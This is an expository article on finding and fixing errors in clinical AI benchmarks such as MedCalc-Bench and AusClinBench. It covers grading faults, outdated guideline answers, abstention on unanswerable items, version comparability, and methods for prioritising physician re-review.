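The reversed limits are a grading fault, because the stored answer may be correct. A script that multiplies the answer by 0.95 to get the lower limit and by 1.05 to get the upper works for positive numbers. For an answer of −10, it sets the lower limit at −9.5 and the upper at −10.5. No number is both above −9.5 and below −10.5, so the script marks every output wrong.

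Five shared faults account for 107 of the 108 removed items. Correcting the equation, the two scoring rules, the units and the limits could have saved most of those items. The maintainers would have had to recompute the answers and check a sample, but a physician would not have had to work through 107 notes from the beginning.

A corrected item can still contain another fault. Wang and colleagues found the wrong oxygen threshold in APACHE II, and Krohn-Grimberghe found the missing points for chronic illness. A maintainer who fixed only the threshold would still store scores that are too low for some chronically ill patients. Wang and colleagues may also have missed the misspelt liver key, since they did not remove the Charlson items as a group, but the two audits may have covered different releases of the code.

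Other evidence suggests that the deletion was incomplete. Wang and colleagues selected 50 items to test their grading method, replaced two that had wrong reference answers, and then discarded four more with labelling problems. In total, six of the 52 items they looked at were faulty. Ye and colleagues recomputed the answers from the notes and estimated that at least 27% of the test answers were likely wrong or impossible to compute.

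Repairs can also introduce faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited general multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test. MMLU-Pro's developers had used a language model to write extra wrong options. Some of these were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer. A repaired medical item therefore needs another check.

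### Correct answers reached by a wrong method

A wide tolerance can give credit for bad reasoning even when the stored answer is right. Wang and colleagues describe a 57-year-old man with a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527 mg/dL, whose sodium should be corrected for glucose. The correct result is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.248. A language model used the wrong coefficient, did not subtract 100 and got 135.432. The original grading rule accepts anything from 130.39 to 144.11, so this answer counts as correct.

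Wang and colleagues therefore graded four steps separately: choosing the formula, extracting the values, doing the arithmetic and giving the final answer. An output passes only if all four are correct. They also tightened the numerical tolerance, to ±0.005 for an answer with two decimal places. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

Some of that fall may come from the grader, which was a language model. On 46 test questions, it agreed with medical experts about 90% of the time on the formula, 78% on extraction and 88% on arithmetic. The experts agreed with one another on extraction 85% of the time. An output fails if any step fails, so the grader can lower the score by rejecting a single correct step.

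Stepwise grading also depends on correct stored values. If the key lists the diabetic man's albumin as 17.1, a model that correctly reports no albumin level fails the extraction step. The method still helps maintainers because it shows where an output differs from the key. If several models use the right formula and the same values but none reaches the stored answer, the script is a likely cause.

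### Deleting unanswerable items or rewarding abstention

Maintainers can repair a script or specify which visit a question refers to, but they cannot supply an albumin level that nobody recorded. When an item depends on a missing value like this, they can delete it or keep it and make abstention the reference answer.

Wang and colleagues deleted faulty items because keeping them would have distorted the accuracy figures. Deletion is quick and requires no new instructions to the models. Anyone with old outputs can drop the same items and recalculate the scores. Going from 1,048 items to 940 also reduces precision only slightly, widening the 95% margin of error for a model scoring 70% from about 2.8 to 2.9 percentage points. The loss of coverage is greater, since this clean-up removed four of the 55 calculators entirely.

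Ye and colleagues prefer to keep the note and question, change the reference answer to "N/A" and tell models that abstaining is sometimes correct. In their recomputed key, 66 of 887 test items (7.4%) have this answer. They argue that a safe system should recognise unanswerable questions and ask for human review. Incomplete notes are common in practice, and a benchmark without unanswerable items cannot test whether a system responds to them this way.

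The ability to abstain is worth testing because models often lack it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fail on unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a medical example in which ordinary models assumed unstated details and chose a diagnosis, while a model trained to abstain pointed out the missing information.

But offering abstention can change how a model handles answerable questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) added an abstention option to medical multiple-choice questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, abstained on 22.2% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 37.2%. Abstaining on a random 22.2% of questions would have lowered accuracy by almost exactly the same amount (0.222 × 47.8 = 10.6 points), so there was little sign that the model abstained selectively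 on questions it would have got wrong. With worked examples, it abstained on only 1.3%, and accuracy fell from 63.6% to 62.3%. The prompt's wording can therefore affect the score as much as the model's medical ability does.

Deciding that an item is unanswerable also takes judgement. Ye and colleagues told their models to abstain only when information was clearly missing and they could not reasonably infer it, and physicians may disagree about what is reasonable to infer. A bare "N/A" can also leave out useful information. The diabetic man's exact corrected gap is unknown, but a physician can say it is almost certainly above 27. A good grading rule would accept an answer that says the albumin level is missing and gives that range.

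The case for keeping unanswerable items is stronger if maintainers report them separately. On the recomputed key, a model that never abstains could score 92.6% overall while failing all 66 of them. Maintainers could reveal this failure by reporting three figures instead of a single accuracy score: accuracy on answerable items, the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstains, and the share of answerable items on which it abstains. They should keep an item as unanswerable only after a physician confirms that a required value is missing or that the calculator does not apply. Deletion is better when they cannot recover a question's image or text, since what remains may no longer test anything a clinician does.

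## Keeping answers current and versions comparable

A reference answer that was correct when a physician approved it can be wrong a year later because the guidance behind it has changed. It can also be right in one country or state and wrong in another. Maintainers need only replace an answer that was always wrong, such as the anion gap of −2.75. If the guidance has changed, they also need to record the date of the change, because a model that gave the old answer before then was right. If the answer depends on the place, the question has to name the place.

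### The methadone conversion

Ye and colleagues use methadone, an opioid, to show how one question can have several defensible answers. Clinicians compare and add up doses of different opioids by converting them to morphine milligram equivalents, the amount of morphine with roughly the same effect. The 2016 guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave a conversion factor of 12 for methadone doses above 60 mg a day. The CDC's 2022 guideline gives a factor of 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses. Documents from Maryland and Utah that were online in August 2025 still reflected the older factor.

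For a patient who takes 80 mg a day, the two rules give:

older rule: 80 × 12 = 960 mg

current rule: 80 × 4.7 = 376 mg

With MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance, the grading program would accept 912 to 1,008 under the older rule and about 357 to 395 under the current one, so no answer could pass under both. A stored answer of 960 was correct before the change and may still match the document a clinician in Utah works from, but an auditor comparing it with the current CDC guideline would call it an error.

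Most patient notes in MedCalc-Bench come from case reports, which may describe care from years ago. A question about a patient's daily opioid dose does not specify whether to apply the rule from that time or today's rule.

Naming the rule and its edition in the question makes clear which version the answer should follow. Questions that use other calculators need this too. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave models no formula, they sometimes recalled a different edition from the one the benchmark expected, such as the 2009 version of a kidney-function equation instead of the 2021 version. An answer tied to a named edition stays correct, but the question then tests whether a model can apply a stated rule. To test whether a model knows the current rule, maintainers have to leave the edition out, specify the place and date, and keep the answer up to date.

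### How AusClinBench tracks its sources

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must currently follow. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote the questions, which cover government subsidies for medicines, billing, professional regulation, vaccination and screening, and signs that a patient needs urgent care.

Each item has a record of where its answer came from. When writing the item, Epstein stores four things with it:

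- the web address of the source
- the date of access
- the exact sentence that supports the answer
- the date on which the rule took effect.

Later, an automated check downloads the source again and looks for the stored sentence. If the sentence is gone, the rule may have changed and someone needs to review the item.

In one public item, for example, a medical practice wants its website to quote three genuine reviews in which patients praise a named doctor. The law forbids this, and the maximum penalty for an individual is $60,000. The supporting text includes that figure, so if parliament raised the penalty, the stored text would no longer match the published law. The check needs no clinician until it finds a mismatch, but it can raise false alarms, such as when a website rewords a page without changing the rule.

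Epstein also used the source text to find out why models fail. Twenty-eight models answered each question twice between July and October 2026, once with the governing rule in the prompt and once without it. A program marked an answer correct only if every part matched the key, and the models could decline to answer. Without the rule, accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%.

In 791 cases across all models and questions, a model answered incorrectly without the rule, with it, or both. In 684 of these (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. Some of these cases were easy to correct because the rule stated part of the answer word for word on 37 questions, but the share was still 81% on the remaining questions. Most failures therefore came from not producing the current rule rather than from misapplying it.

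Epstein tried to find the source of each wrong answer from the ten models tested in July. Of the 153 answers Epstein could classify, 66% followed an older Australian rule, 22% followed another country's rule and 12% matched no rule. Another 418 wrong answers remained unclassified, so the true proportions could be quite different. But answers to individual questions show both outdated and foreign guidance. On a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models were wrong and 25 gave the earlier rule. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance.

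### The rheumatic fever answer

One of Epstein's own reference answers was out of date. The question was about the minimum duration of preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager who has had one episode of acute rheumatic fever, an inflammatory illness that can damage the heart valves, but has no heart disease. Epstein's answer, taken from a 2017 review article, was 10 years or until age 21. The 2020 edition of the Australian guideline had changed this to 5 years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer, and the October 2026 edition kept the change.

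The stored answer was therefore years out of date before the first model ran. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer, and the program marked them wrong. Eight gave the 2017 answer and got credit for it.

Epstein found the error while analysing the results and corrected it in release 1.4.1, on 23 October 2026. Epstein regraded the models' saved answers, so no model had to answer again. Eighteen models gained a correct answer and eight lost one, which changed each of their scores by about 0.7 percentage points. A nineteenth model had given the current answer but also declined, so it still got no credit.

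The answers that models gave with the rule in the prompt could not be corrected. Epstein had supplied the 2017 text, so those answers only showed whether a model could follow an outdated rule. Release 1.4.1 leaves all 28 of these results blank. The correction changed none of the study's main findings, but it affected how strongly the results support a verdict on Epstein's pass mark.

Epstein reports that the automated check missed the outdated answer but gives no reason. Most likely, the source page had not changed. A 2017 journal article normally stays online as published, so the stored sentence would still be there. This kind of check detects edits to a page, but not a new document that replaces it.

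Several additions could have caught the error:

- **Citing the guideline itself.** The review article summarised guidance that another body issues. A link to that body's current guideline page would have led to the new edition.
- **Searching for successors.** A program could look for later guidance on the same topic from the same organisation and alert the maintainers when it finds any.
- **Setting a review date.** A clinician could confirm each answer every three years, even if its source looks unchanged. For 142 items, that means about 47 a year.
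- **Looking at what models answer.** When 19 of 28 models give the same answer and it differs from the key, someone should check the source.

Agreement among models justifies checking the answer key but not changing it. On one AusClinBench billing question, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that the primary source contradicted. Searching for a newer edition of the source would probably have helped most here, because one had been available for six years. A second reader might also have noticed the problem, and Epstein plans to have two other general practitioners review the key.

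### Whether models notice that guidance has changed

Language models could do some of this searching if they can tell old guidance from new. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with real guideline changes. They collected 23,195 candidate papers from the PubMed Central archive and used a language model to link guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 series. Models then extracted and checked recommendations that had changed between editions, which gave 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the newer recommendation, the older one, two wrong options and "I don't know".

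GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 70.7% of the time and the older one 15.1%. Models did worse on more recent guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping sharply at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidance appears more often in training data because more papers cite it. A recent guideline can therefore be in the training data and still influence the model less than the one it replaced.

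When questions asked what an earlier edition had recommended, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the newer edition. Naming the edition makes the reference answer definite, but it does not ensure that a model can recall that edition. A maintainer who wants to test calculation alone should include the formula in the prompt.

The "newer" recommendations in this benchmark come from guidelines published between 2008 and 2026. Some may also be out of date, because the collection contains only papers in PubMed Central and an organisation may have published a later edition elsewhere. Epstein's rheumatic fever answer had a similar weakness.

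An auditor has the slightly different task of deciding whether a stored answer still holds. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each of 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes. They used these pairs to build DriftMedQA, a set of 4,290 patient scenarios, and measured how often seven models endorsed the current advice and rejected the outdated advice.

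| Model | Endorsed current advice | Rejected outdated advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 27.8% |

These models were poor at rejecting outdated advice, but their knowledge of guideline history may not be the reason. A model that endorsed everything would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so a tendency to agree could explain some of the gap. The outdated advice was also invented rather than taken from old guidelines, so the study tests whether a model notices an altered recommendation. The models tested are also at least two generations behind those available in late 2026.

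When Wu and colleagues added retrieved guideline text to the prompt, every model they tested this way endorsed current advice more often. But two small models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, became worse at rejecting outdated advice.

In Epstein's tests, all ten July models improved when they could search the web, reaching 84% to 95% accuracy. They improved even on questions for which the easiest answer to find was outdated or foreign. Guan and colleagues found less benefit from search tools, with changes ranging from a 3.15% loss to a 14.14% gain. The studies used different models, tools and questions, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

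A model with web search is still a reasonable first screen for outdated answers, as long as a clinician confirms what it finds. Like a physician reviewer, the model should answer the question before it is given the stored answer, because many models in DriftMedQA accepted outdated advice that sounded plausible.

### Repairing, replacing or retiring items

Maintainers can also replace old items with new ones. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from recent case reports and designed to be updated twice a year. The first edition uses reports published in the first half of 2025. Language models turned each report into a series of questions that follow the patient from first assessment to later treatment. After a model screened out flawed questions, 239 physicians reviewed the rest. The finished edition has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

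The physicians spent 1,772 hours on the review, at a cost of about $42,000. They approved 1,822 cases, an average of about 58 minutes and $23 per approved case. At the same rate, two editions a year would take more than 3,500 physician hours and cost about $85,000. By contrast, correcting the rheumatic fever answer required one person to read one guideline.

Adding new items is more expensive than correcting the answer key, but it protects against memorisation, because correcting the key does not remove old items from a model's training data. In a pilot study by Wang, Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when they came from the period its training covered, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer when they came from later. Memorisation may explain part of that gap, but the later cases may also have involved newer medical knowledge or been harder.

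Epstein publishes only 30 of the 142 questions to limit memorisation. This keeps the rest usable for longer, but outside clinicians cannot check them for errors.

New items are not always current, either. The LiveClin physicians checked that each answer agreed with the case report and that a reader could work it out from the information given. Neither check shows that the treatment follows current guidelines. A report published in 2025 may describe care from several years earlier, in a country with different rules. New items can also contain mistakes, and every replacement makes it harder to compare a model's score with earlier ones.

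Repair is therefore better when an item still tests something useful and only its answer has changed. Replacement makes more sense when models have probably memorised the items. A maintainer can combine the two by keeping a fixed group of old items in every edition. If a model's score rises on the new items but not on the fixed ones, the new items are probably easier.

Sometimes a benchmark isn't worth maintaining because it no longer separates the best models. *MedQA*, an exam-style benchmark, reached this point in 2026 on the leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI no longer runs it on new releases, though it keeps the old results online. In the last update, in April 2026, the top nine models scored between 96.02% and 96.52%. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error at that level is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the order of those nine means little.

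Errors in the answer key may account for some of the remaining 3.5% of misses, and if so, a higher score could be a bad sign. Checking the key again would use physician time to rank models that are almost equal. The test can still identify a weak model, since GPT-4o Mini scored only 72%, but an archived version is enough for that.

### When old scores remain comparable

A maintainer who corrects an item also has to decide what to do with existing scores. That decision depends on whether the correction changes the model's input or only how the program grades the model's output.

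| Change to the benchmark | What to do with earlier results |
|---|---|
| New reference answer or tolerance | Regrade the stored outputs |
| Item removed | Leave it out and recalculate the scores |
| New wording in the note, question, options or instructions | Run the models again on that item |
| New items | Run the earlier models on them, or report them separately |
| New models only | Keep the earlier scores |

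AusClinBench's releases include most of these kinds of change. Releases 1.3 and 1.4 only added models, so earlier scores remained valid. Release 1.4.1 changed one answer in the key, and Epstein regraded the stored outputs. Releases 1.1 and 1.2 changed the questions because the grading program had been marking correct answers wrong for their wording, for example when a model wrote "the entire limb" and the key had "entire_limb". Epstein added a list of answer options to 11 questions and reran every model on them.

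Regrading alone would not have fixed the wording problem. On the nine questions changed in release 1.2, models had failed both with and without the rule in 107 cases. Ignoring capital letters, dashes and underscores would have turned only 25 of those failures into passes. After the answer options were added, every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 percentage points. Some of that rise may have occurred because picking an answer from a list is easier, so Epstein warns against comparing scores across those releases.

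Rerunning a model after a benchmark correction adds uncertainty to the comparison. Developers withdraw old models, and a later run under the same name may reach a different system. Identical runs can also differ. When Epstein ran one model twice in July, the results matched in 276 of 284 cases (97.2%), so a change of a point or two after a rerun may have nothing to do with the correction. Model outputs are worth storing because they can be regraded without running the model again.

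Scores can change even when the questions and answer key stay the same. AusClinBench originally excluded any question that no model could answer, assuming it was unclear. When newer models answered some of these questions, those questions returned to the test and counted against the older models. The restored questions, together with repairs to two other items, moved the July scores by up to about 1.4 points. A fixed list of scored items for each release prevents such shifts.

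A release note should contain enough detail for someone else to work out which results still hold. For the rheumatic fever item, it should give the item's identifier, the old and new answers, the guideline edition and its effective date, the reason for the change and the person who approved it. It should also state that Epstein regraded the answers to the question alone and left the others blank. For the whole release, the note should list every item added or removed and any change to the prompts, tolerances or exclusion rules. Earlier versions should remain available under their own numbers.

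The reason for changing an answer determines which past scores need correcting. If the answer was always wrong, every past score that used it needs regrading. If it was correct until 2020, results from 2019 are still a fair record of how models performed then.

### The MedCalc-Bench releases

MedCalc-Bench has changed a great deal between releases, and its release notes explain little. Khandekar and colleagues published the original version, now called v1.0, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. According to Ye and colleagues, Khandekar's team posted v1.1 and v1.2 in November 2025, each as a replacement for v1.0. In December the team opened a separate repository for MedCalc-Bench Verified, which they described as a replacement for v1.2.

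Ye and colleagues estimate that v1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations, and they found similarly extensive changes in Verified. Both later test sets have 1,100 items, compared with 1,047 in v1.0. The release notes mention fixes to calculators and replacements for some mismatched notes, but they do not explain how items were chosen, excluded or checked. The stored outputs from v1.0 are therefore of little use for estimating a score on v1.2.

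The Verified release was supposed to fix faults in the key and grading, but Krohn-Grimberghe's audit, published in March 2026, found 19 in its test set, including the ten APACHE II items. Ye and colleagues could not find an account of how the items were verified, and the repository still looked unfinished after its revision of 19 January 2026.

People also keep using the old version. In January 2026, Anthropic announced "Claude for Healthcare" and reported MedCalc-Bench scores for its models, but it did not say which version it had used or publish its evaluation code. Ye and colleagues tried to identify the version by running two of the same models on v1.0 and v1.2 with the settings Anthropic had described, including extended reasoning and Python code execution.

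| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported score | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, v1.0 | 50.7% | 62.6% |
| Ye and colleagues, v1.2 | 65.3% | 80.5% |

Anthropic's figures fit v1.0 much better than v1.2. The reproduced scores were 2.8 and 8.2 points above the reported ones on v1.0, and 17.4 and 26.1 points above them on v1.2. Web search, which Anthropic had not mentioned, made too little difference to explain the gap between versions. But the match for Sonnet 4.5 is not close even on v1.0, so Anthropic probably used a different prompt or a different way of reading the final answer. If the announcement had named the version, it would not have been necessary to infer it from the scores.

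Haiku scored 14.6 points higher on v1.2 than on v1.0, and Sonnet scored 17.9 points higher, although the models were the same. Corrected answers could explain the rise, but so could easier notes or clearer questions. Separating these causes would require comparing scores on the items that both versions share.

A difference of that size can undermine rankings that mix versions. Krohn-Grimberghe gave a mid-sized model, GLM-4.6V, the formula for each calculation, and it scored 81.5% on Verified. He describes this as better than all published results, including the 74% from reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning model took the original test, and Krohn-Grimberghe graded GLM-4.6V partly with newly corrected calculators. GLM-4.6V's lead of about 7.5 points is only half of what Haiku gained from a change of version. The evidence that formulas help is much stronger, because GLM-4.6V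 scored 51.9% without them on the same 1,100 items.

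## Choosing which items physicians should re-review

A team with time for 50 physician reviews can check fewer than one in twenty of the 1,047 items in the original MedCalc-Bench test split. Its choice of items determines how many wrong answers it corrects and what it can conclude about the 997 items it doesn't review. These aims conflict because reviewing the most suspicious items yields the most corrections but reveals little about the remaining answers.

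### The budget problem

Let B be the number of readings a team can afford, where one reading means one physician working one item once. For each item i, let pᵢ be the probability that the reference answer is wrong, cᵢ the expected number of readings it takes to settle the item, and vᵢ the value of correcting it. The team wants the set of items S that gives

the largest Σ pᵢvᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ B

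with both sums taken over the items in S. When each item uses only a small part of the budget, a nearly optimal method is to rank items by pᵢvᵢ ÷ cᵢ and work down the list until the readings run out.

Suppose the maintainers make the following guesses about three items. They measure value by the number of reference answers the same correction would fix.

| Item | p | v | c | pv ÷ c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
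| Body mass index that differs from a second calculation | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Coma score from a note that omits movement | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Comorbidity index for a patient with liver disease | 0.5 | 12 | 1 | 6.0 |

The comorbidity item comes first, even though its answer is less likely to be wrong than the body mass index answer, because a fault in the script would affect 11 other patients too. Once a physician has reviewed it, reviewing the other 11 items becomes much less useful, so the team should update the ranking as results come in. A simple way is to review one or two suspicious items per calculator before going back for more. Five shared faults accounted for nearly all the items that Wang, Xia and colleagues deleted from MedCalc-Bench, so five well-chosen reviews might have exposed those faults.

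The hardest quantity to estimate is p, and most ranking methods are ways of guessing it without a physician.

### Comparing the key with a second calculation

The most direct method is to have a separate program or model derive each answer again from the same note and compare it with the reference answer. Triage flags the item if the two answers differ by more than the benchmark's tolerance, or if one is a number and the other an abstention. Ye and colleagues' recomputed answers make this comparison possible for MedCalc-Bench.

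The method assumes that the two answers go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose a share e of the stored answers and a share f of the new ones are wrong, and that two wrong answers never match. Triage then flags every wrong stored answer, plus a share f of the correct ones, so the precision (the share of flagged items that really are wrong) is

precision = e ÷ (e + (1 − e)f)

If 27% of the stored answers and 9% of the new ones are wrong, precision is 80%. If maintainers later reduce the share of wrong stored answers to 5% and use the same triage again, precision falls to 37%, and physicians would spend most of their time confirming correct answers. A team therefore can't assume that later rounds will be as precise as the first.

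Triage will miss an item if both calculations make the same mistake. For example, two language models may both mistake a haemoglobin level for albumin, or both apply an outdated conversion factor.

A stricter version flags a question only when two models give the same answer and the answer key has a different one. In a study of clinical pharmacology questions reported in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), this method caught 35.3% of the faulty questions, and 54.6% of its flags were right. With 87 results, those percentages correspond to 6 faults caught, 11 missed and 5 false alarms. About 14% of the unflagged questions were therefore faulty, so a team could not safely assume that an unflagged question was correct.

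### Active label cleaning

Some items need more readings than others, and a ranking can account for this. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) try to correct as many image labels as possible with a fixed number of new labels. They treat every error as equally important, so v = 1 for all items.

Their method uses a model that gives a probability to each possible answer. For an item with one stored answer, the score is

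Φ = −ln p(stored answer) − H, where H = −Σ p ln p

The first term is large when the model thinks the stored answer is improbable. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is large when the model is unsure, and subtracting it moves ambiguous items down the list. With two possible answers, the scores work out like this:

| Probability of the stored answer | −ln p | H | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
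| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Physicians would see the first item early because its answer is probably wrong and they are likely to agree quickly. The second might need several readings before a majority agreed on one answer.

Near the bottom of the list, the score can rank an item below one that is less likely to be wrong. With two possible answers, the score is lowest when the stored answer has a probability of about 0.78, so an item with a 22% chance of being wrong comes after one with a 5% chance. This matters only if physicians have time to review items that far down the list.

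Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method by simulation. They used images that already had several labels each, drew new labels from the known distribution, and kept drawing until one label had a majority. On 26,600 chest X-rays, random choice needed three times as many new labels as the ranking to bring the share of correct labels to 90%. On a set of everyday photographs, random choice needed 2.5 times as many. The largest saving they report is fourfold.

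The X-ray set began with 87.3% of its labels correct, so reaching 90% required correcting only about 700. These errors were probably among the easiest to find, and the advantage over choosing labels at random should shrink as a team works down the list.

The score is also harder to apply to medical calculations, which have no fixed list of possible answers. A team could run a language model 20 times on an item and use the share of runs that give each answer, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would look certain.

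Rare cases cause another problem. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (Khanal, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that selection based on the first term alone tends to treat correct labels for uncommon diseases as errors, because the model has seen too few examples to predict them. In a set of skin images with half the labels deliberately corrupted, this method overlooked the correct labels for dermatofibroma, an uncommon benign growth. On a clinical benchmark, physicians could waste time re-reviewing correct answers about unusual patients.

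Postponing ambiguous items also requires recognising them, and physician disagreement in HealthBench was hard to predict, with an AUC of 0.58 (0.5 is chance). Where maintainers can recognise an ambiguous item, postponing its review gives them time to repair it first.

### Patterns in models' right and wrong answers

If many models have already taken a test, their results can reveal suspicious items without anyone reading a clinical note. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of how tests measure ability. When the strongest test-takers miss a question that the weakest get right, the answer key may be wrong.

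Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a ranking. Let Xⱼ be 1 if a model gets item j right and 0 if it does not, and let S be the model's total score. Assume that each model has a single ability θ, and that its chance of getting item j right, pⱼ(θ), rises with θ. Assume also that models of equal ability succeed or fail on different items independently. The argument then has three steps:

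1. For any two items j and k, the covariance of the results is Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ)). Both probabilities rise with ability, so this cannot be negative.
2. The total is the sum of all the items, so Cov(Xⱼ, S) = Var(Xⱼ) + Σ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ), where the sum covers every other item k.
3. The variance of Xⱼ is positive unless every model gets the same result. Cov(Xⱼ, S) is therefore positive, and so is the correlation between the item and the total.

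A negative correlation between models' scores on an item and their total scores means that an assumption has failed, possibly because the reference answer is wrong. Suppose five models have total scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and only the two weakest match the reference answer to an item. The correlation is −0.87. If the three strongest models all gave the true answer, correcting the reference answer would change the correlation to about +0.87.

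Truong and colleagues base the first assumption on developers' usual practice of summarising an AI model by its average score. If that average contains all the information in the results about the model's ability, the items must follow the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty.

The approach was tested on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. For each benchmark, experts inspected the 50 items with the lowest average correlation with the other items. Depending on the benchmark, up to 84% of the inspected items had a substantive flaw.

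Three of the nine benchmarks were medical: MedQA and the clinical-knowledge and professional-medicine sections of MMLU. The 84% is the best of the nine results, so it may not hold for medical questions. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical sets and found missing images, omitted clinical details and wrong answers. For example, the answer key for one MedQA question lists the arteries of the thyroid as the most likely first site for a thyroid cancer to spread, but the reviewers chose the lymph nodes of the neck.

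Some flawed items have correct reference answers. The reviewers put another MedQA item, about a diabetic emergency, in the "incorrect answer key" category partly because its laboratory values give an anion gap of −9, while the diagnosis requires a high one. But its reference answer, to replace potassium first, is standard treatment at this patient's potassium level of 3.1. The maintainers should correct the laboratory values and keep the answer. Precision figures like 84% therefore overstate how many reference answers a team will change.

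The method cannot flag an item on which every model gets the same result, because there is no correlation to calculate. This happens with the reversed limits in MedCalc-Bench, which cause the grading program to reject every output, so maintainers need a separate list of items that no model gets right. The method also misses an error in the key when the strongest models give the same wrong answer.

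A valid item can correlate negatively with the total score if a benchmark tests more than one ability, so a negative correlation does not prove that the item is flawed. This may happen with MedCalc-Bench items where the correct answer is to abstain, since models that never abstain can still have high total scores. Calculating correlations separately for answerable and unanswerable items would be a fairer test.

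The ranking also depends on which models are included. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a related method, which orders six models by ability and flags questions on which stronger models do unexpectedly worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method flagged 3.79% of questions when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.13% with a mixed group. A team with results from only a few models should treat such a list with caution.

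### Newer scalability coefficients

A scalability coefficient measures how well an item fits with the rest of a test. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose one that also works for partial credit and numerical scores. For items i and j, they find the never-decreasing function of the results on i that best predicts the results on j. R² is the share of the variation in j that this function explains, and the coefficient is

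Mᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ × R²ᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is +1 if models that do better on i tend to do better on j, and −1 if they tend to do worse. An item's fit is its average coefficient with all the other items, and reviewers start with the lowest.

The coefficient assumes one dominant ability but no particular curve linking ability to success. If two items are scored only right or wrong and have a negative correlation, the best never-decreasing function is a flat line, so R² is zero and the sign has no effect. An item with a wrong answer key then looks the same as one unrelated to the rest of the test.

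Hardy and colleagues report that the coefficient matched or beat established measures on two human tests and three AI benchmarks, none of them medical. Some of the study's lists of faulty items came from Truong and colleagues, whose experts inspected only items that a correlation had already flagged. Faulty items that correlations miss would therefore count as good in this comparison, which favours measures that resemble correlations.

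### A model that audits the key

A language model can also read the question and judge the answer directly. The November 2026 audit in *From Small to Large*, in which 125 of 136 objections survived a second reviewer's defence of the key, shows where such objections concentrate. The authors shuffled together three groups of questions, and the auditor did not know which group a question came from:

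| Group | Questions | First objections | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 |
| All twelve models missed the keyed answer | 107 | 68 | 65 |
| Random sample of questions that all twelve solved | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A team that can get only a few physician reviews could start with the 65 questions in the second group whose objections survived. This list complements the correlation method, which cannot rank questions that every model missed.

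Without clinicians' verdicts, the auditor's precision is unknown, and the second reviewer may reject the same correct answers as the first. The lack of objections in the third group suggests that false alarms are rare on easy questions. But if the answer key and all twelve models had made the same mistake, the auditor might have made it too.

Auditors may find some faults much more easily than others. Moore and Diana describe a dental study in which GPT-4 caught all 7 duplicate options but only 1 of 6 incorrect or missing answers. Newer models should do better, but a team would still want to test its auditor on known errors. Truong and colleagues report 98% precision for o1, an earlier OpenAI model, on 100 GSM8K questions. About 93% of the faults in that study were grading problems, such as a program that rejected "15.0" when the key had "15". An auditor needs no medical knowledge to spot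 such problems, and a team can fix them without a physician.

### Clinical harm

All of these methods estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, but not how much harm the error could cause if a developer used the answer to train or approve a model. Bernhardt and colleagues give every error the same value, while Truong and colleagues and Hardy and colleagues rank items only by how suspicious they look.

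Errors differ a great deal in how much they could matter to a patient. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that an expert found five errors in 100 claims from an AI system that answers questions about European heart guidelines. Two of them gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats a minute instead of 170. Another turned advice that doctors should consider a treatment into a firm recommendation, which could matter more to a patient.

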